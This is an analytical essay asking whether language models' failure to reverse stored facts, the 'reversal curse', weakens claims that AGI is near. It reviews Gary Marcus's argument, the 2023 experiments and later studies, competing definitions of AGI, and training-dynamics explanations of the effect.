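# Do failures of basic relational reasoning count against the claim that language models are close to AGI?

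## The claim, the argument and the terms

Large language models are computer programs that learn to continue text. Several companies that build them are trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches capable humans across most cognitive tasks, and some of their leaders think it is near or already here. Critics point to tasks that people find trivial but the models get wrong. One such task is reversing a fact. A person who has learned that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer can normally say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, but *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported that language models often cannot.

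Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a persistent critic of the field, read the paper and asked in his newsletter: "Can we really say we are close to AGI", when a system that must have met billions of symmetrical relationships in training "still stumbles on such an elementary relationship"? He left most of the argument implicit. A fair reconstruction would be:

1. A system with general intelligence must be able to make elementary relational inferences, such as the step from "a is b's mother" to "b is a's child".
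2. Current language models fail to make them.
3. The failure is not superficial. It comes from the way these systems learn, so more data and larger models will not remove it.
4. So current language models are not close to AGI.

Marcus based premise 1 on a 1988 paper by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, who expected any creature that understands a in relation to b to understand b in relation to a. Premise 2 rests on the 2023 experiments, in which models trained on made-up facts scored about zero when asked for each fact in reverse order. For premise 3 he cited his own 2001 book, *The Algebraic Mind*, which argued that neural networks lack explicit variables, the placeholders that let a rule about x and y apply to anything put in their place. Without variables, he argued, a network cannot reliably apply a rule beyond its training examples, and no set of examples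 covers every case.

Anyone who replies that people also struggle to recall things backwards is denying premise 1. Berglund and colleagues raise this reply, using the alphabet as their example, though they know of no human effect as stark as the one in their models. Marcus dismissed the comparison in a footnote, saying he would not want a calculator to be slower and less accurate on 999.252 × 13.1 than on 100 × 13 just because a human would be. That is reasonable for a calculator, but AGI usually means human-level performance, and a lapse that capable people share cannot show that a machine falls below that level.

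One can challenge premise 2 by pointing out that models do make the inference when the question includes the original fact, or that newer models may no longer fail. Berglund and colleagues add that models learn to predict what people would write, which is not always what is true, so a model might have drawn the inference and still not state it when asked. Researchers who attribute the failure to the order in which training texts present facts, and expect different training to fix it, are challenging premise 3. But very large training sets may hide the failure rather than fix it, because they probably state many useful facts in both orders, and a model that has seen both can answer without making the inference.

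One can also accept all three premises and reject the conclusion. Even if language models need a new mechanism, AGI could be near, provided that mechanism is also near. Marcus wrote in 2023 that the field needed "genuinely new ideas", perhaps neurosymbolic ones, meaning systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. By November 2026 he thought the companies had quietly adopted them. In an interview recounted in Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026), he said that since late 2023 firms have surrounded their models with conventional programming while giving the public a simpler account. Engineers call this software a harness. It carries out the model's requests and controls what information the model receives. It probably does not supply what Marcus asked for in 2001, since Infobae describes it as managing permissions, tools and memory without any understanding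 of the subject at hand. Still, a conclusion about language models alone may not apply to the products that companies now build around them.

### Symmetric, inverse and transitive relations

Suppose that Ana is the mother of Ben and Clara, and that Ben is the father of Dora. "Sibling of" is a symmetric relation, meaning that it holds in both directions whenever it holds in one. Ben is Clara's sibling, so Clara is Ben's. "Parent of" and "child of" are inverse relations, because Ana is Ben's parent exactly when Ben is Ana's child. "Ancestor of" is a transitive relation, meaning that if one person is an ancestor of a second, and the second is an ancestor of a third, then the first is an ancestor of the third. Ana is an ancestor of Ben and Ben is an ancestor of Dora, so Ana is an ancestor of Dora. "Parent of" is not transitive, since Ana is Ben's parent and Ben is Dora's, but Ana is Dora's grandmother.

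Participants in this debate use "symmetry" loosely. Marcus called the result a "symmetry fail" and illustrated it with Tom Cruise and his mother, but "mother of" is not symmetric. "Mother of" and "son of" are roughly inverses (the exact pair is "parent of" and "child of", because mothers also have daughters and sons also have fathers). The word better fits the examples of Berglund and colleagues, who read "A is B" as "A = B", because identity is symmetric. They intended each of their invented descriptions to pick out one person, so if Daphne Barrington is the director of a certain film, the director of that film is Daphne Barrington. This would not work with "Daphne Barrington is a director".

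The questions about real celebrities have a different form. "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" is also an identity, and swapping its two sides gives "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother". But answering "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" requires finding a person whose mother she is. In general, this backward question can have more than one right answer, because a mother may have several children even though each person has only one biological mother. Some of the difficulty of such questions may therefore have nothing to do with logic.

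Fodor and Pylyshyn discussed a different property, systematicity. A mind is systematic in their sense if, whenever it can think that a stands in relation R to b, it can also think that b stands in relation R to a. Someone who can think that Ana loves Ben can also think that Ben loves Ana, whether or not either thought is true. Marcus treated their 1988 passage as a direct anticipation of the reversal result, but a model could understand a sentence about Pfeiffer's son and still be unable to supply his name.

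### Stored facts and facts in the prompt

A language model contains a very large number of adjustable numerical values, called weights. In training, the model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then changes the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. For a text of tokens w₁ to wₙ, training aims to increase the sum of log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) over all positions t. Each term covers a token given the tokens before it, so a sentence with Cruise's name first and his mother's second trains the model to produce her name after his but adds no term for producing his name after hers.

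A stored fact is one that the model retains in its weights from training. A fact in the prompt is one that the user, or the software around the model, puts into the text that the model reads when it answers, and this does not change the weights. The difference is like that between an exam taken from memory and an open-book exam.

Owain Evans, who led the 2023 work, told Marcus that a model that has memorised who Cruise's parent is fails when asked whose parent Pfeiffer is, but succeeds if the prompt includes the memorised fact. Marcus did not dispute that models behave this way. He attributed the success to "matching a template" and objected that nobody should have to ask in a special way to get the answer. Success with a fact in the prompt is good evidence that a model can carry out the inference, but much weaker evidence that it forms a coherent body of knowledge from its training data,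 which Marcus was also asking for.

### Three ways of defining AGI

How plausible premise 1 is depends on how AGI is defined, and there is no agreed definition. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, thinks of AGI as a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain, according to Mint's profile *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. On that view premise 1 is nearly true by definition, because a system that lacks an elementary form of inference lacks part of the range. *Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind study that Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* summarises, instead proposes grading systems by how broad their abilities are and how well they perform, so a system can be fairly general even if it has gaps in its abilities.

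Another approach is economic. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a relational failure counts only to the extent that it makes a system worse at such work. An assistant that cannot recall an actor's name from his mother's can look it up, but one that confuses which of two companies owns the other is not much use to a lawyer. Premise 1 becomes an empirical claim about jobs, and the word "most" means that a system could have many weaknesses and still qualify as AGI.

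The last approach focuses on learning. Afifi-Sabet, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, describes AGI as intelligence that can reason as people do and learn new capabilities outside its training data. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, built its benchmark ARC-AGI-3 to measure how efficiently AI systems acquire new skills in unfamiliar environments. If efficient learning is what matters most, the failure to reverse stored facts counts heavily against a model, because a model that must see a fact in both orders needs more text than one that can reverse the fact itself. But ARC-AGI-3 tests learning within a session, from what the model has just seen and done, so a model could do that well and still learn inefficiently in training.

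None of these definitions settles whether AGI is close. The claim that a system is AGI is about the present, so one clear failure can refute it if the definition includes the ability in question. Marcus's comparison with mathematics, in which the number 9 refutes the conjecture that all odd numbers are prime, fits this case. The claim that a system is close to AGI is a forecast. A present failure can make the forecast less probable, by an amount that depends on how long such failures tend to last, but it cannot refute it outright.

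"Close" can also mean either a short time away or a short distance away. Mark Chen, who heads research at OpenAI, meant distance when he estimated in August 2026 that the company had come about 80% of the way to AGI. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) notes that this was an internal estimate and that there is no scale to check it against.

### Who thinks AGI is near

The earliest dates for AGI come from people who run or supply the laboratories. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told TIME in August 2026 that before the end of the year the company would have a system he would consider AGI. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back and decide that AGI was created "about this time", possibly with this model, and added that he personally thought "we're there". Tech Trenches notes that the launch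 materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations, which is the closest thing the company has to a measurement under its charter. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* recounts that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips the laboratories buy, posted that "AGI has arrived".

Altman's more recent statements are mostly about what comes after AGI. In a 30 November post, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), he wrote that society would "soon" have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports that he said at an Amazon conference in December that he expected progress to speed up again in 2027. Dario Amodei, who heads the rival laboratory Anthropic, also sees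 an acceleration and dates it to roughly the summer of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues for slowing down because of it.

Hassabis has changed his forecast the most in a short time. In December 2025 he said AGI was five to ten years away, in May 2026 he put it around 2030, and later that year he said two to three years. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports these forecasts alongside the gaps he listed in April, including continuous learning, memory, and reasoning, where basic logical mistakes still occur. So he accepts something close to premise 2 but still expects AGI by 2028 or 2029. He must think such mistakes can be fixed by then, so he disagrees with Marcus about either premise 3 or the step to the conclusion. His forecasts, too, should be discounted somewhat, because he has acknowledged that some of his urgent language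 was meant to make governments and the public take the subject seriously.

One can also take the early dates seriously without committing to any of them. By November 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. In that month's newsletter *AI #195*, Zvi thought that AI able to do all remote work might arrive within a year if trends continue and nobody slows down, but also that it might not.

The research firm Forrester classes Astra as an early form of competent AGI that needs close supervision, while Diario TI reports that the AGI Society finds the published evidence insufficient for the claim.

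Marcus also disputes it. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on the day of the launch, he called the system impressive and said he felt vindicated, because on the ARC puzzles it had built explicit symbolic models of its surroundings, much as he had long urged. He said success on those puzzles did not prove AGI, and he expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". He challenged OpenAI to try the model on ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had bet on at the end of 2024, none of which, as far as he knew, any AI had managed. He labelled all this very tentative. His verdict on Astra does not mention reversed facts, which in 2023 had tempted him to give up writing about language models altogether. In November, *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026) repeated his complaint that language models are unreliable, this time mainly as a reason to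 doubt that they will pay for themselves.

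## The reversal experiments of 2023 and what Gary Marcus inferred from them

The 2023 paper by Berglund and colleagues reports three experiments. In the main one, they taught models facts about invented people, then asked for each fact in both orders. They also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities and their parents, and trained models on instructions that put the answer before the question. In all three experiments, the models did far worse in one order than in the other. They call this failure the reversal curse.

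| Test | Model | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people, name first in training | GPT-3 (largest size) | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Invented people, description first in training | GPT-3 (largest size) | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Celebrities: naming the parent, then naming the child | GPT-4 | 79% | 33% |
| Instructions: question first, then answer first | Llama-1 | above 80% | below 7% |

### Invented people

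Real facts make poor test material because outsiders do not know how often they appear in a company's training data, or in which order. So the researchers had GPT-4 invent names and matching descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They sorted these pairs into three groups of 30. In the first group, every training sentence put the name first. In the second, the description came first. In the third, the model saw both orders, in separate documents. With 30 wordings of each fact in each order its group used, there were 3,600 short documents.

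They then fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on these documents. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of texts. They tested each fact with ten new wordings and counted an answer as correct only if it matched exactly. An exact match is easier with a name than with a long description, which partly explains why the name-first group reached only 50.0% even in the trained order.

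A score of zero can hide partial learning, since the right name might have become more probable without becoming the model's top choice. The paper checked for this by comparing the probability of the right name, given its description, with that of a random other name from the same training set. If reading "[name] is [description]" had taught the model anything about the reverse, the right name should on average be more probable. Across three models trained at each of four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion weights, none of the twelve comparisons showed a significant difference. In eleven of them, the wrong name was on average slightly more probable.

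They also tried hard to make the failure go away:

- They ran 20 combinations of training settings on the smallest GPT-3 and 12 on a small Llama model from Meta.
- They included the group of facts in both orders, hoping the model would pick up the pattern that such facts reverse.
- They paraphrased every fact, which had helped models generalise in their earlier work.
- They enlarged the dataset to 40,000 documents. The smallest GPT-3 then produced the right name 99.9% of the time in the trained order and never in reverse.
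- They used prompt tuning, a method that leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts a set of extra inputs instead.
- They rewrote the material as questions and answers, which became the instruction test.

None of these attempts worked. One critic objected that the training files split each sentence into a prompt and a completion, and reported better results without the split. The objection is sensible, because a model scored only on the completion is not trained to produce a name that always appears in the prompt. But Berglund and colleagues say that they scored both parts, and a later replication, described below, addresses the objection more directly.

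A more serious weakness is that the experiments use fine-tuning as a substitute for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. The authors could not afford to test pretraining, but they cite two other groups whose results are consistent with theirs. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models from scratch on synthetic facts and found the same complete failure. Roger Grosse and colleagues estimated how much individual training texts influence the output of pretrained models with up to 52 billion weights. Texts that presented information in the same order as the question had far more influence than texts that presented it in the opposite order.

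### Celebrities and their parents

The celebrity test made the paper famous, but it is much weaker evidence. The researchers took the 1,000 most popular people on the film site IMDb and asked GPT-4 who their parents were. It was right 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 celebrity-parent pairs. They then gave GPT-4 each parent's name and asked for a child. Since it might name a brother or sister of the celebrity, they asked ten times and counted at least one correct answer as a success. GPT-4 reached 33% under this generous rule. They also report 28%, apparently the average over the ten attempts.

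The 33% covers only the 1,573 pairs for which GPT-4 had already answered the forward question correctly, so its forward score on those pairs is 100% by construction, not 79%. Picking pairs this way also exaggerates the gap somewhat. If GPT-4 recalls a fact only some of the time, the pair is included only when GPT-4 happened to answer the forward question correctly, whereas no such selection is made on its backward answers.

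The bigger problem is that nobody controlled how often each order appears in the training data. According to The Decoder, Owain Evans explained the result this way. He thought the data describe Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother much more often than they describe Cruise as her son. That is plausible, because people write about the star and mention the parent. But it makes the 33% hard to interpret. GPT-4's training data may have contained those facts in both orders, in which case its correct answers required no reversal. Its failures might reflect an inability to reverse, or just the difficulty of recalling anything from an obscure name. "The Reversal Curse" describes this test as indirect and the conclusions from it as tentative.

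Refusals may also have lowered the score. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, who include most parents of celebrities. The prompt probably encouraged refusals too, since it included an instruction to answer "I don't know" when the model did not know, along with an example. To check, the researchers ran the test on Llama-1 models that had not been trained to act as assistants. These models were also much better at naming the parent than the child, so refusals do not fully explain the gap.

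Berglund, Tong and colleagues conceded in a forum note that GPT-4 could sometimes name Tom Cruise when they changed the prompt. They expected more reliable failures with less famous actors whose surname differs from their parent's, such as Gabriel Macht, presumably because a shared surname makes guessing easy. After the paper's success, many web pages named Cruise as Pfeiffer's son, and models trained after September 2023 were probably trained on some of them, as Zero To Mastery's course page *Exercise* points out. Because of this contamination (the presence of test answers in training data), a current model's answer of "Tom Cruise" is not evidence either way.

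### Instructions in the wrong order

In the last test the researchers trained Llama-1 models of three sizes on 1,100 instructions for answering particular questions, such as answering "What was your favorite book as a child?" with "Charlotte's Web". One version of the instructions had the form "Answer [question] with [answer]", and the other had the form "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". For 1,000 of the questions the training data also included examples of the instruction being followed, and the researchers tested the models on the remaining 100.

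Models trained on text that put the question before the answer got more than 80% of the questions right. When the answer came first, accuracy stayed below 7%, and the researchers think even those correct answers were lucky guesses, because the answers tend to fit the topic of the question.

This test has attracted less attention than the one about celebrities, but it is better evidence of what kind of failure this is. The two versions of the instruction mean the same thing, so a model only has to act on an instruction whose parts came in an inconvenient order. It does not have to work out that a relation holds in the other direction, or know anything about mothers and sons. The failure therefore looks more like a fault in how the models store what they read than like bad logic.

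### Tests on newer models

GPT-3 and Llama-1 are old models, but the controlled result has held up on newer ones. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026), Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry ran four reversal tests with ordinary next-token training. For the test with invented celebrities, they used Gemma 3, an open model that Google released in 2025. Accuracy in reverse was near zero on all four tests. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) describes a version with married couples and another with parents and children, each using 100 random pairs of real-life names. Each name has only one partner, which removes the problem that a mother may have several children. Models trained on one direction still scored zero in the other.

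Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, went further and fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model that can reason in writing before it answers. They used the 2023 dataset, but also trained the model to produce randomly chosen names from it without any cue, so that it had practised producing every name. This answers the objection about prompts and completions. Fine-tuning alone still failed completely, even when the model had 16 attempts at each question. Contamination can't explain this failure, although the dataset has been public since 2023, because leaked answers would have raised the score.

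The researchers then trained the model to think before answering, by rewarding it for correct answers. After this, it got some of the reverse questions right, but its success rate on a single attempt stayed low, well below what the same model achieves with the facts in the prompt. In one successful example they reproduce, the model was asked for the free-diver who swam with the Kraken. It recalled one invented person after another, including an architect, a hoverboard racer and a novelist, and checked each description against the question until one matched. Each check ran from name to description, the order the model was trained on, so the model found the answer by searching, without reversing any fact. A search like this is feasible with 120 invented people, but among all the people a model has read about, it would depend on having some clue about where to look.

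The broadest test on real facts is more favorable to the models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each fact links two things in the order the article mentions them. For example, one fact is that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. The direct question asks where Oasis played their first gig, and the reverse question asks which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk. To separate failing to recall a fact from never having learned it, the researchers first checked whether a model could reproduce the fact when given the passage that leads up to it. They compared the two directions only on facts that passed this check.

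GPT-5 without thinking answered 82.9% of the direct questions and 74% of the reverse ones. With thinking, the gap shrank from about 9 points to 2. All the models except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on the reverse questions.

Comparing this result with GPT-4's 33% does not show that models have learned to reverse. Calderon and colleagues kept only questions with a single correct answer, and Wikipedia facts are relatively prominent, so other texts probably state many of them the other way round. Their test, like the celebrity test, does not control for this. It does show that a user who asks a good 2025 model about the kind of thing Wikipedia covers will seldom notice the failure. Neither this study nor the Gemini one covers GPT-6 Astra, which came out months after both.

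Calderon and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from a multiple-choice version of their test. Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any model, and they were easier for nine of the 13. They take this to mean that the models hold the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it. That is a reasonable reading, but there is a simpler explanation. With "Oasis" among the options, a model can go forward from Oasis to the Boardwalk, as Gemini did with its invented celebrities. It could then pick the right answer without having stored anything in the reverse direction.

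### Should the sentences reverse at all?

When the linguistics blog Language Log discussed the paper by Berglund and colleagues, one commenter defended the models' failure to reverse statements as "proper caution", since a sentence like "Socrates is a man" does not reverse. Others replied that "the composer of" a given work is unambiguous, and that the definite article is a clue that a sentence states an identity. One added that a model that always reversed would be just as bad, because something that reasons should be able to tell which sentences reverse.

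A description that seems to fit only one person can still fit another. The first version of the paper used the sentence "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany", and another commenter pointed out that, counting from 1871, the ninth was Friedrich Ebert. The later version replaces Scholz with Valentina Tereshkova, the first woman in space.

Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, generalize the objection, arguing that sentences in natural language are rarely reversible, even when the logical relation is symmetric. "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" makes a different point from "A physical illness is the same as a mental illness." "Night and day" suggests a contrast, while "day and night" suggests something that never stops. Even 2 + 2 = 4 does not convey quite the same thing as 4 = 2 + 2. They allow that one might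 expect truly symmetric knowledge to reverse, but language models learn from utterances, which are not symmetric.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives the condition for a fair test. If the training data includes the fact ARB, meaning that A stands in relation R to B, the test must ask for A given B under the inverse relation R⁻¹. Swapping A and B alone is not enough. If the relation has no such inverse, a model that answers anyway is reversing a fact it should not reverse.

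These are good reasons to drop the slogan "A is B, so B is A", but they do not explain the experimental results. Weissweiler and colleagues describe differences of emphasis and suggestion, none of which affects who composed a piece of music. The models also failed on husbands and wives, which are proper inverses, and the instruction test does not require an inverse.

The probabilities the models assigned are even harder to explain as caution. If only some sentences can be reversed, a cautious learner that has read that Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" might not name him confidently when asked who composed it. It should still consider him a better guess than a random name. Berglund and colleagues argue that the same holds for ordinary text, because writers vary their word order, so a pairing that appears in one order is more likely than a random pairing to appear in the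 other. The models gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one, although their training data included similar facts in both orders.

The models also don't seem to misunderstand what an inverse relation is. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports controlled experiments that separate such a misunderstanding from the effect of the order of the training text, and attributes the failure to the order.

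### From the experiments to "close to AGI"

Marcus assumed that the training data contain billions of symmetrical relationships. If they do, a shortage of examples cannot be the cause of the failure. In 2023 this was partly a guess, because he had not seen the data. Coda-Forno and colleagues have since run what is in effect a small controlled test of his argument. They trained a model from scratch on an artificial world of 20,000 facts, showed it 99% of them in both directions, and tested whether it could reverse the other 1%. With ordinary next-token training, it could not. Marcus was right on this point, and more examples of the same kind do not look like the solution.

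Marcus's conclusion about the cause is less secure. He described the result as the latest case of a problem he had been reporting since 1998, when he found that neural networks had great trouble generalising identity. Few people believed him at the time, and a peer reviewer called the work a "terrorist attack on connectionism". If it is the same problem, his case is stronger, because a weakness that has lasted through 25 years of progress is less likely to be fixed in the next two.

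But the resemblance is loose, because Marcus's older argument was about items outside the training examples. When the fact was in the prompt, GPT-3 reversed it almost perfectly, even though it had never seen the invented names. So it had learned some rule for reversing that it could apply to new items. It could not apply that rule to facts it had stored, which is a real defect but not quite the one his 2001 book predicted.

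Marcus's comparison with a mathematical counterexample fits the claim that a language model will generalise any pattern that is common enough in its training data. The 2023 experiments refuted that claim, and some people seem to have believed something like it. Evans told Marcus that certain readers were very surprised and had thought models "couldn't have such a basic limitation". One clean result was enough to make them change their minds. The comparison does not fit the claim that we are close to AGI, because a single counterexample cannot refute it.

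The comparison has two other problems. First, 9 will never become prime, but a result about GPT-3 may not hold for later models. To extend it to systems built a few years later, Marcus has to assume that the failure will last. The evidence on that is now mixed. The learning failure has lasted into 2026, but its effects on well-known facts have become small. Second, the same standard would have to apply to successes. If one failure could settle what neural networks cannot do, one success could settle what they can do, and Marcus would not accept that. Successes and failures should both be treated as partial evidence, even if Marcus is right to some extent that people are too impressed by successes and pay too little attention to failures.

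Marcus's other conclusion in the same essay, that a system with this flaw has "no business running all the world's software", is easier to defend. Calling a system reliable is much closer to making a claim about all cases than calling it AGI is, and one kind of failure can disqualify a system if it happens often enough. But reliability also depends on what is built around the model. Marcus noted in 2023 that Microsoft's Bing, which supplemented its language model with other methods, did somewhat better on known facts, though he doubted the improvement would extend to invented ones.

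One early reader liked the paper but drew a very different lesson from it. In a forum discussion, the reader wrote that such limits do not imply that machine learning is a dead end, that AGI is a long way off, or that AGI will share them. The reader thought an AGI told that A is B will probably also know that B is A, but that this ability might appear suddenly at some scale or come from a new algorithm, rather than arrive gradually. People may also have been wrong about what AGI must be able to do, the reader wrote, since models have turned out to be surprisingly useful despite such failures. One of the paper's authors added that the limitation could hardly be a great handicap if nobody had noticed it before.

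This is logically correct, but "does not imply" is a weak conclusion, and the possibilities the reader listed are not equally well supported. Nothing so far suggests that scale alone will fix the problem, suddenly or otherwise. Berglund and colleagues saw no improvement from 350 million to 175 billion weights, and plain fine-tuning did no better on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A new algorithm might fix it, but then Marcus was right that the field needed a new idea, and the disagreement is about how long it takes to find one. If AGI does not need the ability, his argument fails whether or not anyone finds such an algorithm. GPT-5 answered 74% of the reverse questions with no sign that it had learned to reverse anything, which is some evidence that AGI does not need the ability, at least for knowledge of well-documented facts.

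## Why a stored fact does not reverse, and attempts at repair

The 2023 experiments showed that models trained on a fact in one order fail to produce it in the other, but did not explain why. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, traced the failure partly to next-token prediction, and much later work agrees. Text in which A comes before B trains the model to raise P(B | A), the probability of B given A, but not P(A | B), which answering a reverse question requires.

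A language model's accurate estimates for two names in one order do not determine its estimates for the reverse order. The model estimates which word comes next, and "Cruise, then Pfeiffer" and "Pfeiffer, then Cruise" are different events in a text. Bayes' rule, P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B), connects the two directions only when the probabilities come from a single distribution over pairs of people.

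### One training step, worked through

A very small model shows why learning in one direction does not spill over. Suppose every text consists of two tokens. The model has an input vector e_x and an output vector u_x for each token x, and a matrix W of adjustable weights connects them. Its score, or logit, for y as the token after x is

logit(y | x) = e_x·W·u_y

To get probabilities, the model exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum over the whole vocabulary. Training on the text "A B" means reducing the loss

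L = −log P(B | A) = −e_A·W·u_B + log Σ_v exp(e_A·W·u_v)

Differentiating L with respect to W and taking a step of size η against the gradient changes the weights by

ΔW = η e_A (u_B − ū)

Here ū is the mean of all the output vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently assigns after A. The product is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number in e_A times the j-th number in u_B − ū.

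The effect on the trained direction is

change in logit(B | A) = η (e_A·e_A) × (u_B − ū)·u_B

The first bracket is the squared length of e_A, which is always positive, and the rest is positive too if the output vectors are nearly orthogonal (at right angles to each other). So B becomes more likely after A. For the reverse direction, the same ΔW gives

change in logit(A | B) = η (e_B·e_A) × (u_B − ū)·u_A

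Now the first bracket measures how far the input vectors of A and B overlap. Two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. For unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions, the typical overlap is about 0.03. The same small factor multiplies the change in every other logit after B, so P(A | B) barely changes.

In the simplest case the overlap is zero, and W is a table with one row for each input token and one column for each output token. If the vocabulary has four tokens and every entry starts at zero, one training step on "A B" with a step size of 1 raises the entry for B in row A by 0.75 and lowers the other three by 0.25. This lifts P(B | A) from 25% to about 48%. P(A | B) depends only on row B, which the step does not change, so it stays at 25% however often the step is repeated.

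Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, proved that this holds over a whole training run. Their version uses a single set of fixed random vectors for input and output, which leads to the same kind of update. To give the model a chance to learn the pattern, they trained it on every pair in both orders, except for one pair that it saw in only one order. If the vectors have enough dimensions, the loss on the training texts can become arbitrarily small while the loss on the missing direction stays high. They then proved a similar result for a one-layer version of the transformer, the network design behind current language models. It reads three-token sentences in which one arrow stands for a relation and the opposite arrow for its inverse. In the direction it has not seen, the probability of the right answer never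 rises above 1/M, where M is the size of the vocabulary, which is no better than choosing a token at random.

The proofs confirm the derivation, but they are weaker evidence on whether a model could learn a rule for reversing. The two-token model has no word for the relation. In the one-layer transformer, the assumptions make the prediction depend only on the first entity, so the arrow that marks the relation has no effect. A model that ignores the relation cannot learn that one relation is the inverse of another, however many examples it sees.

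The experiment in the same paper is therefore more informative than the theorems. Zhu and colleagues trained a 24-layer GPT-2-style model, which can use the arrow, on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in one order only. It learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than a uniform guess on the 60 missing reversals. As in the small model, the weights from A to B were large and those from B to A were near zero.

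Zhu and colleagues point out that an obvious remedy, a loss that treats both directions alike, would also train a model to turn "John is tall" into "tall is John".

### Meaning or access

None of this settles whether a model that fails on a reverse question has also failed to learn what the relation means. The question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son cannot settle it, because it changes both the relation word, from "mother" to "son", and the order of the names, giving the second and asking for the first.

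The controlled study *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* separates these two changes. The researchers invented people with three-part names and wrote template sentences about their jobs and their relations to one another, including inverse relations such as father and son and symmetric relations such as friend. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch only on these sentences. The text stated each relation from both sides for most of the people, but for a test group it might say that A is the father of B and never that B is the son of A.

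One question was then "Who is the son of A?" To answer it, the model has to connect "son" with "father", but it can still go from A to B as in training. At the best settings, accuracy was above 95% for both inverse and symmetric relations. Another question was "Who is the father of B?" The training text states this fact in the same words, so the model only has to recall it in the opposite order. Accuracy was far lower, and it fell as much for symmetric relations as for inverse ones, even though a symmetric relation such as "friend" uses the same word in both directions.

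On questions about facts that the text did state, accuracy peaked at about 50% when the fact linked two people. Half of the questions were forward and half were reversed, so a model that got nearly all the forward ones right and hardly any of the reversed ones would score roughly 50%.

This is good but not conclusive evidence that the models lacked access to the fact in one direction rather than misunderstood the relation. If A has only one relative in the data, a model that linked A with B and ignored the relation word would also answer "Who is the son of A?" correctly. The researchers raise a similar worry about the questions they asked with the facts in the prompt, which the model might answer just by matching names.

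Those prompt questions were about people who did not appear in training, and the text supplied the fact, as in "A is the father of B. B is the son of ...". Accuracy was near zero with 2,000 training groups and rose steeply to above 95% as the researchers added more. Even a two-layer model improved to about 85%. Varied wording also helped. With 10,000 groups, models answered 13.5% of the inverse questions correctly when trained on one wording of each group, and 95% when trained on ten.

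More data had the opposite effect on stored facts. Accuracy on the test group's unstated relations fell from above 95% with little data to below 5% with 200,000 training groups. The researchers think that the models lacked the capacity to memorise so many names, and deeper models did recover much of the lost accuracy. The same training text can therefore improve a model's grasp of a relation while worsening its memory for particular people, and a single score for "relational reasoning" would not separate the two.

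### The binding hypothesis

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suspect that the order of the text is not the whole cause, and that transformers also fail to bind what they learn about a person into one concept. They first replaced each person's name and each relation with a single trainable vector, which has no spelling, and trained ordinary transformers on facts about thousands of people in both directions and about others in one direction. The models learned to reverse, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98 in the missing direction. This measure is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The scores are slightly inflated because Wang and Sun report the best value reached on the test questions during training.

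They then gave each person a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, and trained models to predict the names. Accuracy fell to 0.0% regardless of network depth.

Wang and Sun's success without names seems to contradict the result of Zhu and colleagues, whose 24-layer model also had one token per entity but failed. Scale probably explains the difference. Zhu and colleagues had 140 pairs to learn the rule from, while Wang and Sun had between 2,500 and 100,000 entities and trained for three million steps. The theorems do not cover this case because they hold for much simpler models.

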